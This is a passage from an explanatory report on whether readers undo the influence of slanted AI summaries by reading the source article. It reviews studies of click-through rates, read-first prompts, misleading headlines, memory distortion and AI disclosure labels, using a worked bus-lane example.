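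Even without an AI summary, more than half of these searches ended with no visit to an outside site, and summaries have made this more common. Summaries also appear more often than they used to. They appeared in 18% of searches in Pew's data and 42% in Agarwal and Sen's, although the two samples differ too much for an exact comparison.

Most of the remaining clicks went to ordinary search results rather than the pages the summary cited. Agarwal and Sen estimated that links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.38 clicks per search, people opened a cited source about three times per hundred searches.

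Clicks also seemed to fall more among older people and among people comfortable with AI tools. In the search-page experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who trusted AI were more easily influenced by its summaries. If people who are comfortable with AI also tend to trust it, those most influenced by a slanted summary may also be the least likely to open the article.

Surveys are more encouraging. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Among all respondents in the 27 markets surveyed, the figure is 4%, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is low mainly because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news.

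These self-reports conflict with the tracking data less than they seem to. Chatbot users follow the news unusually keenly, and a person who clicks once in ten answers might honestly call that "often". The institute also warns that what people say and what they do may differ. The more useful finding is that chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify a story or find out more about its source. Apparently, a minority of readers do use the article as a check.

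### How far they would have to read

Someone who clicks through to an article may not read all of it. Agarwal and Sen also measured how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left almost at once, and found no difference between the two groups. Google had said that its AI summaries send publishers better visitors, but on these measures, people who click despite a summary are no more thorough than anyone else. However, neither measure records which paragraphs someone has read, and a page can stay open while nobody is reading it.

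How much of the article someone needs to read depends on where the omitted material appears. Someone who has seen the supporter's summary and then reads the first three sentences of the bus-lane article will find the date of the vote, the faster buses and the rise in passenger numbers. Two of those three sentences favour the lane, so the skew of this part is 67 − 40 = +27 points, and the article will seem to confirm the summary.

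Two sentences later, the reader reaches the shops' lower takings and the longer car journeys, and the skew falls to zero. The loss of parking comes in sentence 7 and the traffic in the side streets in sentence 9. An opponent's summary made of sentences 4, 5 and 7 would be easier to correct, because the article begins with two points for the lane. Reading only the first few sentences can therefore correct one campaigner's slant or reinforce the other's, and the reader cannot tell which has happened.

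A rough calculation shows that this defence protects only a small share of an audience. Suppose 1,000 people see the supporter's summary at the top of a Google page. At Pew's rates, 10 of them click a link in the summary and 80 click an ordinary result. Even if all 90 land on the bus-lane article, half of them get past sentence 5, and reading completely corrects their impression, only 45 of the 1,000 people are protected. If the summary had moved average opinion by 0.28 standard deviations, as the liberal version did in the history experiment, correcting those 45 people's impressions would reduce the shift to 0.27. If all 90 read to the end, it would fall to 0.25.

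Reading the full article may still work very well for those who do it. A town councillor who reads the whole article before the vote benefits regardless of what the other 999 people do.

### Slanted, paywalled and missing sources

Even readers who finish the full article depend on its quality. The article on election funding in Jachim and colleagues' main illustration was an opinion piece, so someone who read all of it would have seen only one side's case. A slanted article can do more harm than no article, because the reader takes its agreement with the summary as confirmation. The reader then needs a second account from a different source, which for the bus lane could be the council's report on the trial or a statement from the shopkeepers.

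Paywalls give the maker of a slanted summary an advantage over its readers. Jachim and colleagues chose outlets without paywalls or logins so that their program could easily collect the articles. But a campaigner with a subscription can copy three sentences from a paywalled article by hand, and most people who see those sentences will be unable to check them against the original.

*The open access effect in social media exposure of scholarly articles* (2021) explains that people who share a link to a research paper may also be sending others to a paywall. The publisher Springer Nature offers a partial remedy called SharedIt, which creates links to free-to-read versions of subscription articles. People can post these links anywhere. A newspaper could do the same for any article that a summary cites. But the person who posts the summary would still have to use the free link, and someone who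 wants to mislead has a reason not to.

Sometimes readers have nothing to open because the post cites no source, the page has disappeared, or the summary describes a meeting that nobody recorded. They can then only treat the summary as one party's account and put off any decision that depends on it until a fuller record becomes available.

### Twitter's read-first prompt

If few people open articles on their own, a platform can show a read-first prompt, which asks people to open an article before they share it. Twitter began testing one with some Android users in June 2020. *Read before you RT* (Wagner, 2020) reports that Jack Dorsey, then the company's chief executive, promoted it with the question "Did you read the article you're about to spread?" Users in the test who tried to retweet an article they hadn't opened on Twitter saw a reminder that headlines don't tell the full story, and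 could then open the article or retweet it anyway.

Twitter announced the results of its test in September, and The Next Web (2020) reprinted them. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt to read before retweeting, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some people opened the article and then decided not to share it. The test had run for three months, according to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020).

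Both percentages are relative changes, and Twitter's announcement did not include the starting rates. A 40% rise could take the share of people who open an article from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to 70%. If 25% of Twitter sharers had opened the link before the prompt, as on Facebook, a 40% rise would have brought that share to 35%, with 65% still sharing articles they hadn't opened. The announcement also did not mention a comparison group, and without one it is hard to rule out that people would have opened more articles in the summer of 2020 anyway.

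Twitter counted how often people opened articles, not whether they read them. Tapping the link is the quickest way to satisfy the prompt, and the reader can close the page a second later. The system also recognised only articles that people had opened on Twitter, so someone who had already read the story in print would get the prompt too. If they tapped the link to make it go away, they would add to the 40%.

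The effect may also fade, because people learn to dismiss frequent messages without reading them. Twitter planned to shrink the prompt after each user's first view, which would make it less annoying but easier to ignore. A three-month average combines people who had just seen the prompt for the first time with people who had seen it many times, so it can't show how well the prompt would work after a year.

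The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and hate, includes the idea in its design advice for platforms. ADL's *Read Article Prompt* recommends that platforms count how many people share anyway, how many read the article and then share it, and how many decide not to share. Comparing those counts with the same counts for a randomly chosen group who saw no prompt would answer most of the questions that Twitter's figures leave open. To check whether people had actually read the article, a platform could ask some of them about a fact from the middle of it.

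### Tests of related measures

Researchers have tested other ways of slowing people down before they share. In the online experiment in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, participants who had to explain why a headline was true or false became less willing to share false headlines and stayed as willing to share true ones. That is a good result against fabricated news, but it suggests that the method would not help with the bus-lane summary. A reader who stops to ask whether the buses really ran four minutes faster will conclude that they did, and may share the summary with more confidence. Asking readers what an opponent of the lane would add might work better against a slanted selection of facts.

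The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that in a computer model, a pop-up message reduced the amount people shared but did not by itself improve the quality of what they shared. Quality improved when the researchers added a learning element, such as a short quiz on how to define misinformation. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave, so it justifies testing quizzes on real users but not yet installing them. The difference between quantity and quality matters for slanted summaries because a prompt that cuts sharing of a slanted summary and of the full article by the same amount leaves the balance of what people see unchanged.

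A prompt is harder to add to AI summaries, because someone reading one on a search page isn't about to press a button that the platform could intercept. Agarwal and Sen tested removing the summary altogether, which raised clicks to outside sites by about 61%, from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. This figure is more informative than Twitter's 40% because the starting rate is known and the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

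Moving the summary lower on the page would be a gentler option than removing it. Removing an Overview from the top of the page raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, but removing one from lower down made almost no difference (0.68 with the summary and 0.69 without). Agarwal and Sen caution that the two sets of searches may have differed, because Google decided where the Overview appeared. More clicks also would not necessarily mean that the summary influenced readers less, since its position had only a limited effect in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

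### The cost in time

Telling people to always read the source amounts to telling them to stop using summaries, because people use summaries to avoid reading the article. Among people who use chatbots for news, 39% told the Reuters Institute that they do so because AI is faster than other ways of getting news. The typical AI summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. At 240 words a minute, 20 such summaries take less than six minutes to read, while 20 articles of 800 words take over an hour. The gap is wider for long documents, such as the company filings that Lee and colleagues studied.

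The time AI Overviews save on a search page may matter less than it seems. In Agarwal and Sen's closing survey, people who had gone two weeks without AI Overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches as everyone else, and finding information just as easily. This probably doesn't apply to summaries of long documents. An ordinary search result often answers a simple question almost as fast as a summary does, but a reader facing a 60-page report has no such quick alternative.

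A better approach is to show prompts only when a mistake would do the most harm, such as before someone shares a summary. A person who reads the bus-lane article for three minutes before passing on a summary of it may spare 200 followers a slanted account and the time needed to check it. According to Penn State, Sundar has proposed a stricter version, in which platforms would make people confirm that they have read the full content before sharing it. People could easily give a false confirmation, however, so the requirement might not lead them to read more.

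Decisions with serious consequences are another such moment, but a platform can rarely recognise them. It can detect that someone is about to share a link, but not that they are about to vote, sell shares or change a patient's treatment. Employers are better placed to recognise these decisions. A hospital could require its doctors to open a study before they act on an AI summary of it, and an investment firm could do the same with company filings. This would mean a few full readings a week for people whose job already includes checking.

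Prompts to read an article before sharing it depend on a link, so a campaigner can avoid them by posting the summary as plain text or as a picture. The campaigner has also already read the article and chosen the sentences carefully, so a request to read it would change nothing. Sundar concedes that such prompts won't stop deliberate campaigns. They can only reach people who share the summary in good faith, and on Facebook those who agreed with a link were the least likely to have opened it.

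## Whether reading the full article undoes a misleading summary

Some readers of the supporter's summary will open the bus-lane article and reach the points the summary left out. Experiments on similar cases suggest that reading the article removes more than half of the wrong impression, but not all of it. Most of this evidence comes from studies of misleading headlines and product reviews, so the figure for news summaries could be higher or lower.

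The order of reading also matters. Most people read the summary first, so the article has to change an impression they already hold. Others see the summary after reading the article or attending the event it covers, such as a council meeting. The summary may alter what they remember, and they may see no reason to check it.

### Misleading headlines above complete articles

A headline is a very short summary, and psychologists tested misleading headlines long before AI summaries existed. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) used headlines that were accurate but emphasised a secondary point. In their first experiment, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read the full text of invented stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent rise and a larger long-term fall. Half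 the students saw a headline that matched the main point ("Downward Trend in Burglary Rate"), and half saw one about the recent rise ("Number of Burglaries Going Up").

Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that students scored 58% on a quiz about the story when the headline matched it and 46% when it was misleading. The magazine calls this "12 percent worse", but the second score is 12 percentage points lower, which is a drop of about a fifth. Like the bus-lane summary, the misleading headline gave a true fact and left out a more important one.

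The damage was more limited than the scores suggest. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), quoting a *New Yorker* article on the research, reports that students remembered details that agreed with the headline better than those that didn't, but still drew sound conclusions from the story. The mismatch between headline and story was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for it.

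The result was reversed for opinion pieces, where the headline affected what students concluded but not what they remembered. Big Think describes a piece on fluoride in drinking water that set the fears of an invented spokesman for a citizens' association against the view of major health organisations, which cited 50 years of research. Some students read it under the headline "Fears of Fluoride in Drinking Water" and others read the same text under "Fluoride Beneficial in Drinking Water". The headline swayed their views.

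The bus-lane article is a factual report, but it resembles the fluoride piece in that it has four points on each side and no sentence stating which side is stronger. Someone who has seen the supporter's summary might remember the shops' losses perfectly well but still give them too little weight, which a memory test would not detect.

In a second experiment, 47 students rated a photograph of a crime victim less favourably when the story's headline and opening paragraph were about the culprit, even though the headline didn't mention the victim.

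These are small samples from one university. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports two much larger experiments by Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane. They randomly assigned American adults to an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or one phrased as a question, and showed them either the headline alone or the whole article. They then asked three questions to test recognition (remembering what the article reported) and three to test comprehension (applying it to a new case).

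The first experiment used a *Cosmopolitan* article headed "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", although the research behind it had found only a modest increase in risk. Reading the article raised recognition by 0.73 points out of 3 when the headline was accurate and by 0.67 when it was phrased as a question, but made no difference when it was exaggerated. This suggests that an exaggerated headline could cancel the benefit of reading the full article.

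The second experiment, with 1,674 people and three stories, did not repeat that result. One story had either the headline "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice" or the exaggerated version, "For the first time, researchers eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals".

| Average score out of 3 | Headline only | Full article |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, accurate headline | 1.68 | 2.06 |
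| Recognition, exaggerated headline | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| Recognition, question headline | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Comprehension, accurate headline | 1.63 | 1.83 |
| Comprehension, exaggerated headline | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| Comprehension, question headline | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The researchers reported the headline-only scores for the exaggerated and question headlines. The other figures are calculated from the differences they reported, and may be off by a hundredth or two because of rounding.

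Among people who saw only the headline, an exaggerated headline lowered recognition by 0.55 points compared with an accurate one. Among people who read the whole article, the loss was 0.19 points, so reading removed about 65% of the loss. By the same calculation, reading removed 55% of the loss in recognition from the question headline. For comprehension, it removed 72% of the loss from the exaggerated headline and 78% from the question headline.

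Carcioppolo and colleagues conclude that corrective information in an article is "likely not enough" to overcome a clickbait headline. They are right that some of the misleading effect remained, but their figures also show that reading the article removed most of it. These percentages may overstate how much the article corrected. The accurate HIV headline included a fact that the other headlines withheld, so part of the gap among headline-only readers reflects missing information rather than a wrong impression. The experiments also measured knowledge, not opinion. The headlines had no effect on how much readers thought their own health was at risk.

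### Why a first impression lasts

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first information we receive and adjust too little when more arrives. Ecker and colleagues think that a headline also steers readers towards one interpretation of what follows, and that readers then struggle to update their memory. Sentence 4 of the bus-lane article reports that eleven of the road's forty shops had lower takings. Someone who already believes the trial went well may notice that 29 shops reported no such loss, while someone who has read the opponent's summary may notice that more than a quarter of the shops lost takings.

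Another explanation is the continued influence effect, in which information keeps affecting people's judgement after it has been corrected. In a typical experiment, people read a story about a warehouse fire in which early reports mention oil paint and gas cylinders. A later report says the warehouse contained neither. When asked what caused the explosions, some people still say gas cylinders did.

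Nothing in the bus-lane summary needs withdrawing, because the buses did run faster. Readers themselves infer the wrong idea, that the trial left nobody worse off. Research on implied misinformation suggests that this makes the idea harder to correct. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment with a news story about a jewellery theft. One version stated that the owners' son might have taken the jewellery. Another mentioned only that he was paying off gambling debts. About half the readers then saw a correction explaining that he had been away on business.

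In *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, corrections reduced people's reliance on the misinformation, but much less when the story had implied it than when it had stated it explicitly. A plausible reason is that people hold on more firmly to conclusions they have reached themselves. The correction in the theft story also had the advantage of directly ruling out the suspect, whereas readers of the bus-lane article have to connect the costs reported in sentences 4, 5, 7 and 9 with their earlier impression. In Matthew McGlone's experiments on quoting out of context (2005), a false impression of a speaker could likewise persist even after people saw the full quotation.

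Doubts about a source can also fade. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, reports five experiments in which Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues added words such as "Shocking!" to health headlines. Chinese participants at first believed these headlines less than plain ones, but their belief had risen when they rated the claims again, 54 days later in one experiment and two weeks later in others. It rose even in a two-week experiment where participants had read a short article with the headline.

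Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but stop connecting it with their reason for distrusting it. Reminding participants of the sensational wording did not stop the rise. The result is weaker evidence against full reading than it first appears, because Zhou and colleagues used only true claims and so did not show a false belief surviving a full article. The experiments do raise the possibility that a resident who reads the bus-lane article in April, and sees that a campaigner has picked the best sentences, will remember the faster buses on 12 May but forget that the campaigner was selective.

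### Customer reviews after a reversed AI summary

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come close to directly testing what happens when people read an AI summary and then its source, though they used customer reviews instead of a news article. They took Amazon's AI summaries of reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and made a second version of each with the judgements reversed, so that a camera with a "fast" autofocus became one with a slow autofocus. The 278 participants, all US residents, imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it on a five-point scale after seeing the description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. In half the cases the summary and the reviews disagreed.

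In the researchers' statistical model, a summary that came before the reviews moved attitudes by an average of about 0.9 points in its own direction, and one that came after them moved attitudes by about 0.4. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When they disagreed with the summary, they moved attitudes by roughly 1.4 points, which is more than the summary had moved them. Wang and colleagues had expected people to side with the AI summary when the two conflicted, but people sided with the reviews.

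This result supports advising readers to go to the source, but the experiment does not show whether the summary's influence disappeared completely. That would require comparing the final ratings with those of people who had seen only the reviews at that point, and the published analysis instead compares the sizes of the shifts. Where the two sources disagreed, attitudes stayed the same after the reviews in 22.5% of cases, counting both orders.

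Most of the anchoring came from negative summaries. When shown first, they lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while positive ones raised them by only 0.3. People had probably already formed a fairly good opinion from the seller's description, so their attitudes had more room to fall than to rise. The 0.9 average combines these two very different effects, and a sceptic's summary of a well-liked plan might leave more to undo than a supporter's.

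Participants were not good at judging what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but in about 28% of cases it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had. So a reader who feels that the full article has undone a summary's influence could be mistaken.

The reviews in this test could also correct a summary more easily than the bus-lane article could. A review that calls the camera excellent flatly contradicts a summary that calls it disappointing, whereas the article confirms every statement in the supporter's summary and adds more information. The reviews were as one-sided as the summaries, so they pushed readers strongly towards one view, while a balanced article pushes them only towards the middle. Some participants also said they trusted people over AI. Readers might not make that distinction if a newspaper's own AI tool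 wrote the summary.

### When people know the source first

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied the opposite order. Participants watched an animated clip of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction, and others saw a yield ("give way") sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the clip and answered twelve questions about it, each with two possible answers.

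SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 331 people completed both sessions and 328 of them passed the attention checks. Of those whose summary agreed with the clip, 83.6% correctly identified the sign. Of those whose summary named the wrong sign, 44.8% did, which is worse than guessing. People still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or night.

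The researchers, not an AI tool, introduced the wrong sign. They removed some sentences from AI-written summaries and inserted others so that each misleading version described the sign from the other clip. They told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), neither the stated author nor people's trust in AI or familiarity with it affected the results.

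The 39-point gap overstates the harm done by the misleading summary, because both groups had just read an answer to the question. The accurate summary probably helped some people who had never noticed the sign, and that benefit is part of the gap. Comparing the misled group with people who read nothing about the sign would show how much of the gap is harm.

Sim and colleagues also asked two AI models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for 20 factual summaries of the clips, and 19 of them failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Twenty summaries of two very similar clips are weak evidence about AI tools in general. But almost all of these summaries left out the main event, whereas the study's memory experiment tested a false detail. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether someone who knows the bus-lane article would forget the shops' losses after reading a summary that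 omits them. Ecker and colleagues' results for factual stories suggest that omissions matter, because details that the headline left out were harder to remember.

### Whether the original memory survives

The road sign result is an example of the misinformation effect, in which people change what they report remembering of an event after reading a wrong account of it. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues demonstrated the effect in the 1970s, and Sim and colleagues adapted one of their experiments. Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 1,242 people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then gave some of them a later account with the wrong road sign. They concluded that people build later information into their memory of the event.

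Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that a wrong answer does not prove a changed memory. Someone who never noticed the sign has no memory of it to change, and will repeat what the written account said. Someone else may remember both signs but trust the written account more. They tested this by changing the choice of answers. Suppose that people saw a hammer and later read about a screwdriver. The usual test asks them to choose between the two. McCloskey and Zaragoza instead offered the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. People who had read the wrong account did about as well as people who hadn't, which would be surprising if the screwdriver had replaced the hammer in their memory.

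A rough calculation shows that this objection could account for the road-sign result. Suppose 60 of 100 viewers remember the sign and 40 don't. Without a summary, the 40 guess and half of them are right, so 80 people answer correctly. After a misleading summary, all 40 follow it and are wrong. If a quarter of those who remember the sign also defer to the summary, another 15 are wrong, and 45 people answer correctly. That is almost exactly the observed figure, although nobody in this example has lost a memory. The real proportions are unknown, but a choice between two signs is not enough to support the claim that AI summaries "rewrite" memory.

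The dispute matters more for eyewitnesses than for readers, because a witness who has lost the memory of an accident cannot see it again. Readers can reopen the bus-lane article and find the shops' takings in sentence 4, even if they no longer remember them. If McCloskey and Zaragoza are right, a quick look may be enough, because it only has to remind readers of something they still know and show them that the summary was less reliable than the article. In either case, people who feel sure of their memory have no reason to look.

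There is also less evidence that a misleading summary distorts memory of a text. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people read an article. A control group then did nothing more, while four other groups read an honest summary, read a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control condition, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the strongest effect.

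However, the experiment had only about 36 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large effect, around two thirds of a standard deviation. The slanted summaries that changed opinions in other experiments had less than half that effect. The finding therefore doesn't show that summaries are harmless to people who have read the article, but it is a reason not to apply the 39-point gap from the video experiment to written news.

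Timing may also matter. In experiments by Loftus and colleagues, wrong information misled people more when they received it just before the test than when they received it straight after the event. A councillor who reads the bus-lane article on Monday and the supporter's summary just before Thursday's vote reads them in the worse order. Wang and colleagues found that customer reviews kept their influence when they came last. Readers who have both a summary and its source would therefore do well to read the source last, even if they have read it before.

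### Searching for other accounts

Some people who doubt a summary will search for its subject instead of opening the article. However, Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

The supporter's summary is not false news, so the finding applies only in part. But someone who types "Mill Road buses four minutes faster" into a search engine is likely to find other pages that repeat the figure and don't mention parking. Searching for the council's report on the trial avoids this because it doesn't use the summary's wording. For most readers, checking the article first is safer than doing an open search.

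### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments pairs an accurate but slanted AI summary with the balanced news article it came from. A good test would randomly assign people to read the article alone, the slanted summary alone, the summary and then the article, or the article and then the summary. It would then ask what they think of the bus lane and which facts they remember. Comparing people who read only the article with those who read the summary first and then the article would show how much of the slant's effect remains. Asking everyone again three weeks later would show whether any correction lasts.

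LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes a 2026 paper by Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp that already uses part of this design. In their experiment, graduate business students read financial news articles with or without an AI summary, and the researchers tested what they recalled. Adding a slanted version of each summary would let the experiment test whether reading the full article corrects a misleading summary. The paper also examines trading after 1,734 *Wall Street Journal* articles about 158 companies, where roughly a third of the articles carried an AI summary. This measures how investors trade, but not how much of an article they read.

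The test would have to be large. If a slanted summary shifts opinion by 0.28 standard deviations, as the liberal version did in the history experiment, and reading the article removes 65% of the shift, the remaining effect is about 0.1 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. With 100 people per group, they would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the article had corrected everyone.

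### How much protection the article gives

The full article's protection of an audience is the share of people who open it, times the share of those who reach the material the summary omitted, times the share of the wrong impression that reading that material removes.

The earlier estimate for a search page, that 45 people in 1,000 would be protected, assumed that reading the full article completely corrects the wrong impression. If reading removes only 65% of it, as it did for recognition under exaggerated headlines, the benefit falls to the equivalent of fully correcting 29 people in 1,000.

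| Audience | Open the article | Reach the omitted part | Impression removed | Overall protection | What remains of a 0.28 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see an AI summary on a search page | 9% | 50% | 65% | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| People who share a link on Facebook | 25% | 50% | 65% | 8.1% | 0.26 |
| The same people after a read-first prompt | 35% | 50% | 65% | 11.4% | 0.25 |
| Staff whose employer requires a full reading | 95% | 90% | 65% | 55.6% | 0.12 |

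The opening rates in the first two rows come from studies of real behaviour. The third is the Facebook rate increased by the 40% that Twitter reported, and the fourth is a guess at how well staff would comply. Nobody has measured how many readers reach the omitted material, so those shares are assumptions in every row.

Multiplying the three figures is also accurate only if they are independent, which they probably aren't. People who open an article because they distrust the summary may read further and change their minds more readily than average, which would raise the overall protection. But people who agree with a summary may be less likely to open the article, as with the Facebook links. Those with the most to correct may therefore not read it, which would lower the overall protection.

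So few members of the general public open the article that it hardly matters for them exactly how well reading it corrects a misleading summary. If reading removes 55% of the misleading impression, overall protection on the search page is 2.5%, and if reading removes 78%, it is 3.5%. For staff who have to read the whole source, the same range gives protection of 47% to 67%. A hospital or an investment firm that relies on full reading therefore has much more reason than a search company to find out how well it works.

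## Labels, warnings and training for readers

Since few people open the article, a platform might instead try to change how they read the summary. It can tell them that an AI wrote it, warn them that summaries can be unreliable, point out that this one omits something, or teach them in advance how slanted summaries work. Readers need to respond differently to each of these messages, although people often call them all "labelling".

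| Message | What the reader would have to do | The supporter's bus-lane summary |
|---|---|---|
| "AI wrote this" (a disclosure label) | Infer that the selection may be slanted, and guess in which direction | Doesn't apply if the supporter picked the sentences by hand. If an AI tool picked them, its fair summaries carry the same label |
| "AI summaries can be wrong" (a general warning) | Check the statements, or believe every summary a little less | Every statement passes the check |
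| "This summary leaves out important context" (a specific warning) | Hold off judging until they know what is missing | True and relevant, but somebody has to compare the summary with the article first |
| Training in advance | Notice the one-sidedness unaided and ask what an opponent would add | A trained reader could notice that all three sentences favour the lane |

### What "AI wrote this" changes

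A disclosure label seems to do little to make a text less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not significantly change that rise, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, although 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it.

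The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed up to about 18% of the persuasion (1.73 ÷ 9.74), but is unlikely to have removed half. Reducing the 0.28 shift from the liberal version in the history experiment by 18% would leave 0.23. The comparison is slightly less clear because 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The label also called the AI an expert, unlike an ordinary disclosure label.

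In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested whether a label works differently on slanted text. They gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. One version covered only the benefits and the other covered benefits and costs. For about half of the participants, the article ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support for it. The label's effect did not differ significantly between the one-sided and balanced versions, which suggests that a label lowers trust in a fair summary about as much as in a slanted one.

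Other studies also find a gap between what people think of a text and how it affects them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to follow it. In another experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label said an AI had written them. But someone can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it, so experiments that measure opinion directly are better evidence of persuasion.

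Some of the distrust comes from a misunderstanding. According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human had any part in the text. Platforms use labels such as "AI Info" on Meta's services and "Altered or synthetic content" on YouTube, but none of these phrases would prompt a reader to ask which facts the summary left out.

### Two experiments on AI summaries and rewrites

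Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested labels on readers of the Wikipedia and GPT-4o summaries, in what appears to be the same history experiment. Half of the roughly 1,900 readers learned beforehand whether an AI or people had written their summaries. All the readers then answered three factual questions about each event. Readers of the default AI version did better than readers of Wikipedia, with an effect size of 0.48, and the label made no significant difference. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also did better than the Wikipedia group.

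A label does not seem to stop people learning from an AI summary. The experiment is weaker evidence about slant, because the researchers chose questions that every version could answer, so the test could not detect what a version had left out.

Shu and colleagues reported the effects on opinion, but the main text of their article does not compare readers who saw a label with those who did not. That comparison would have been weak because the groups were too small. Four versions, each with and without a label, made eight groups of about 240 people, and detecting a halving of the 0.28 shift would take about 800 people per group.

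*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) studied slant more directly, but with only 225 people and one article. The University of Delaware researchers had AI models write four versions of a news story about disaster planning, each either balanced or one-sided and in either neutral or emotional language. Forty-five people rated each version without knowing that an AI had altered it. They then learned about the AI, saw the original article and rated the same qualities again. Another 45 people read only the original.

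The neutral, one-sided version most resembles the bus-lane summary, and its readers apparently didn't notice the slant. They rated its bias at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 5.00 for the original article. After the disclosure, trust across the four versions fell by 0.26 points, a small effect (*d* = 0.21), and ratings of bias did not change reliably. The paper's abstract reports a modest improvement in trust, but the figures in the results section show a fall.

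Nobody can tell whether the label caused that fall, because participants received the original article at the same time. Even with the original, they did not rate the one-sided versions as more distorted. The average distortion score was lowest for the neutral, one-sided version (4.35 out of 7) and highest for the neutral, balanced one (4.64), though the difference was not significant. With 45 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The researchers also discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they were off-topic, copied, too short or otherwise unusable, which raises doubts about how carefully the same people completed the ratings.

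### Labels that send people to the source

A label could still help if it made people look at the source. In the laboratory study *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one describing what the AI had done and how editors had checked it. After each article, participants could spend a token to reveal its source. They did this more often with a one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and willingness to subscribe, although about two thirds of participants said they preferred it.

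Revealing a source in this study meant seeing a news outlet's logo and a headline, which is much less work than reading an article. Everyone read the articles without a disclosure in the first session, so growing used to the task may explain part of the increase. Even if a label doubled the share of searchers who open the bus-lane article, from 9% to 18%, the overall protection estimated earlier would rise only from 2.9% to 5.9%.

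Labels also put people who use them honestly at a disadvantage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether they did so voluntarily or because a rule required it. A council press officer who labels a fair AI summary of the bus-lane trial would lose trust in this way, but the campaigner who copied three sentences by hand would not, even if the law required labels on AI text.

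### General and specific warnings

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues report a 2017 experiment that compared general and specific warnings among nearly 3,000 Americans. Most participants rated nine political headlines, six of them false. Some first saw a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one from Facebook. Some saw a tag under four of the false headlines that read "Disputed" or "Rated false" and named two fact-checking organisations.

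The specific tags worked better than the general warning. Without any warning, people thought a false headline was accurate 29% of the time. The "Disputed" tag cut this to 19% and the "Rated false" tag to 16%. On a four-point scale of accuracy, the tags lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.24 and 0.34 points respectively, while the general warning lowered them by only 0.08. The general warning also lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points, so it didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Neither tag measurably reduced people's willingness to share.

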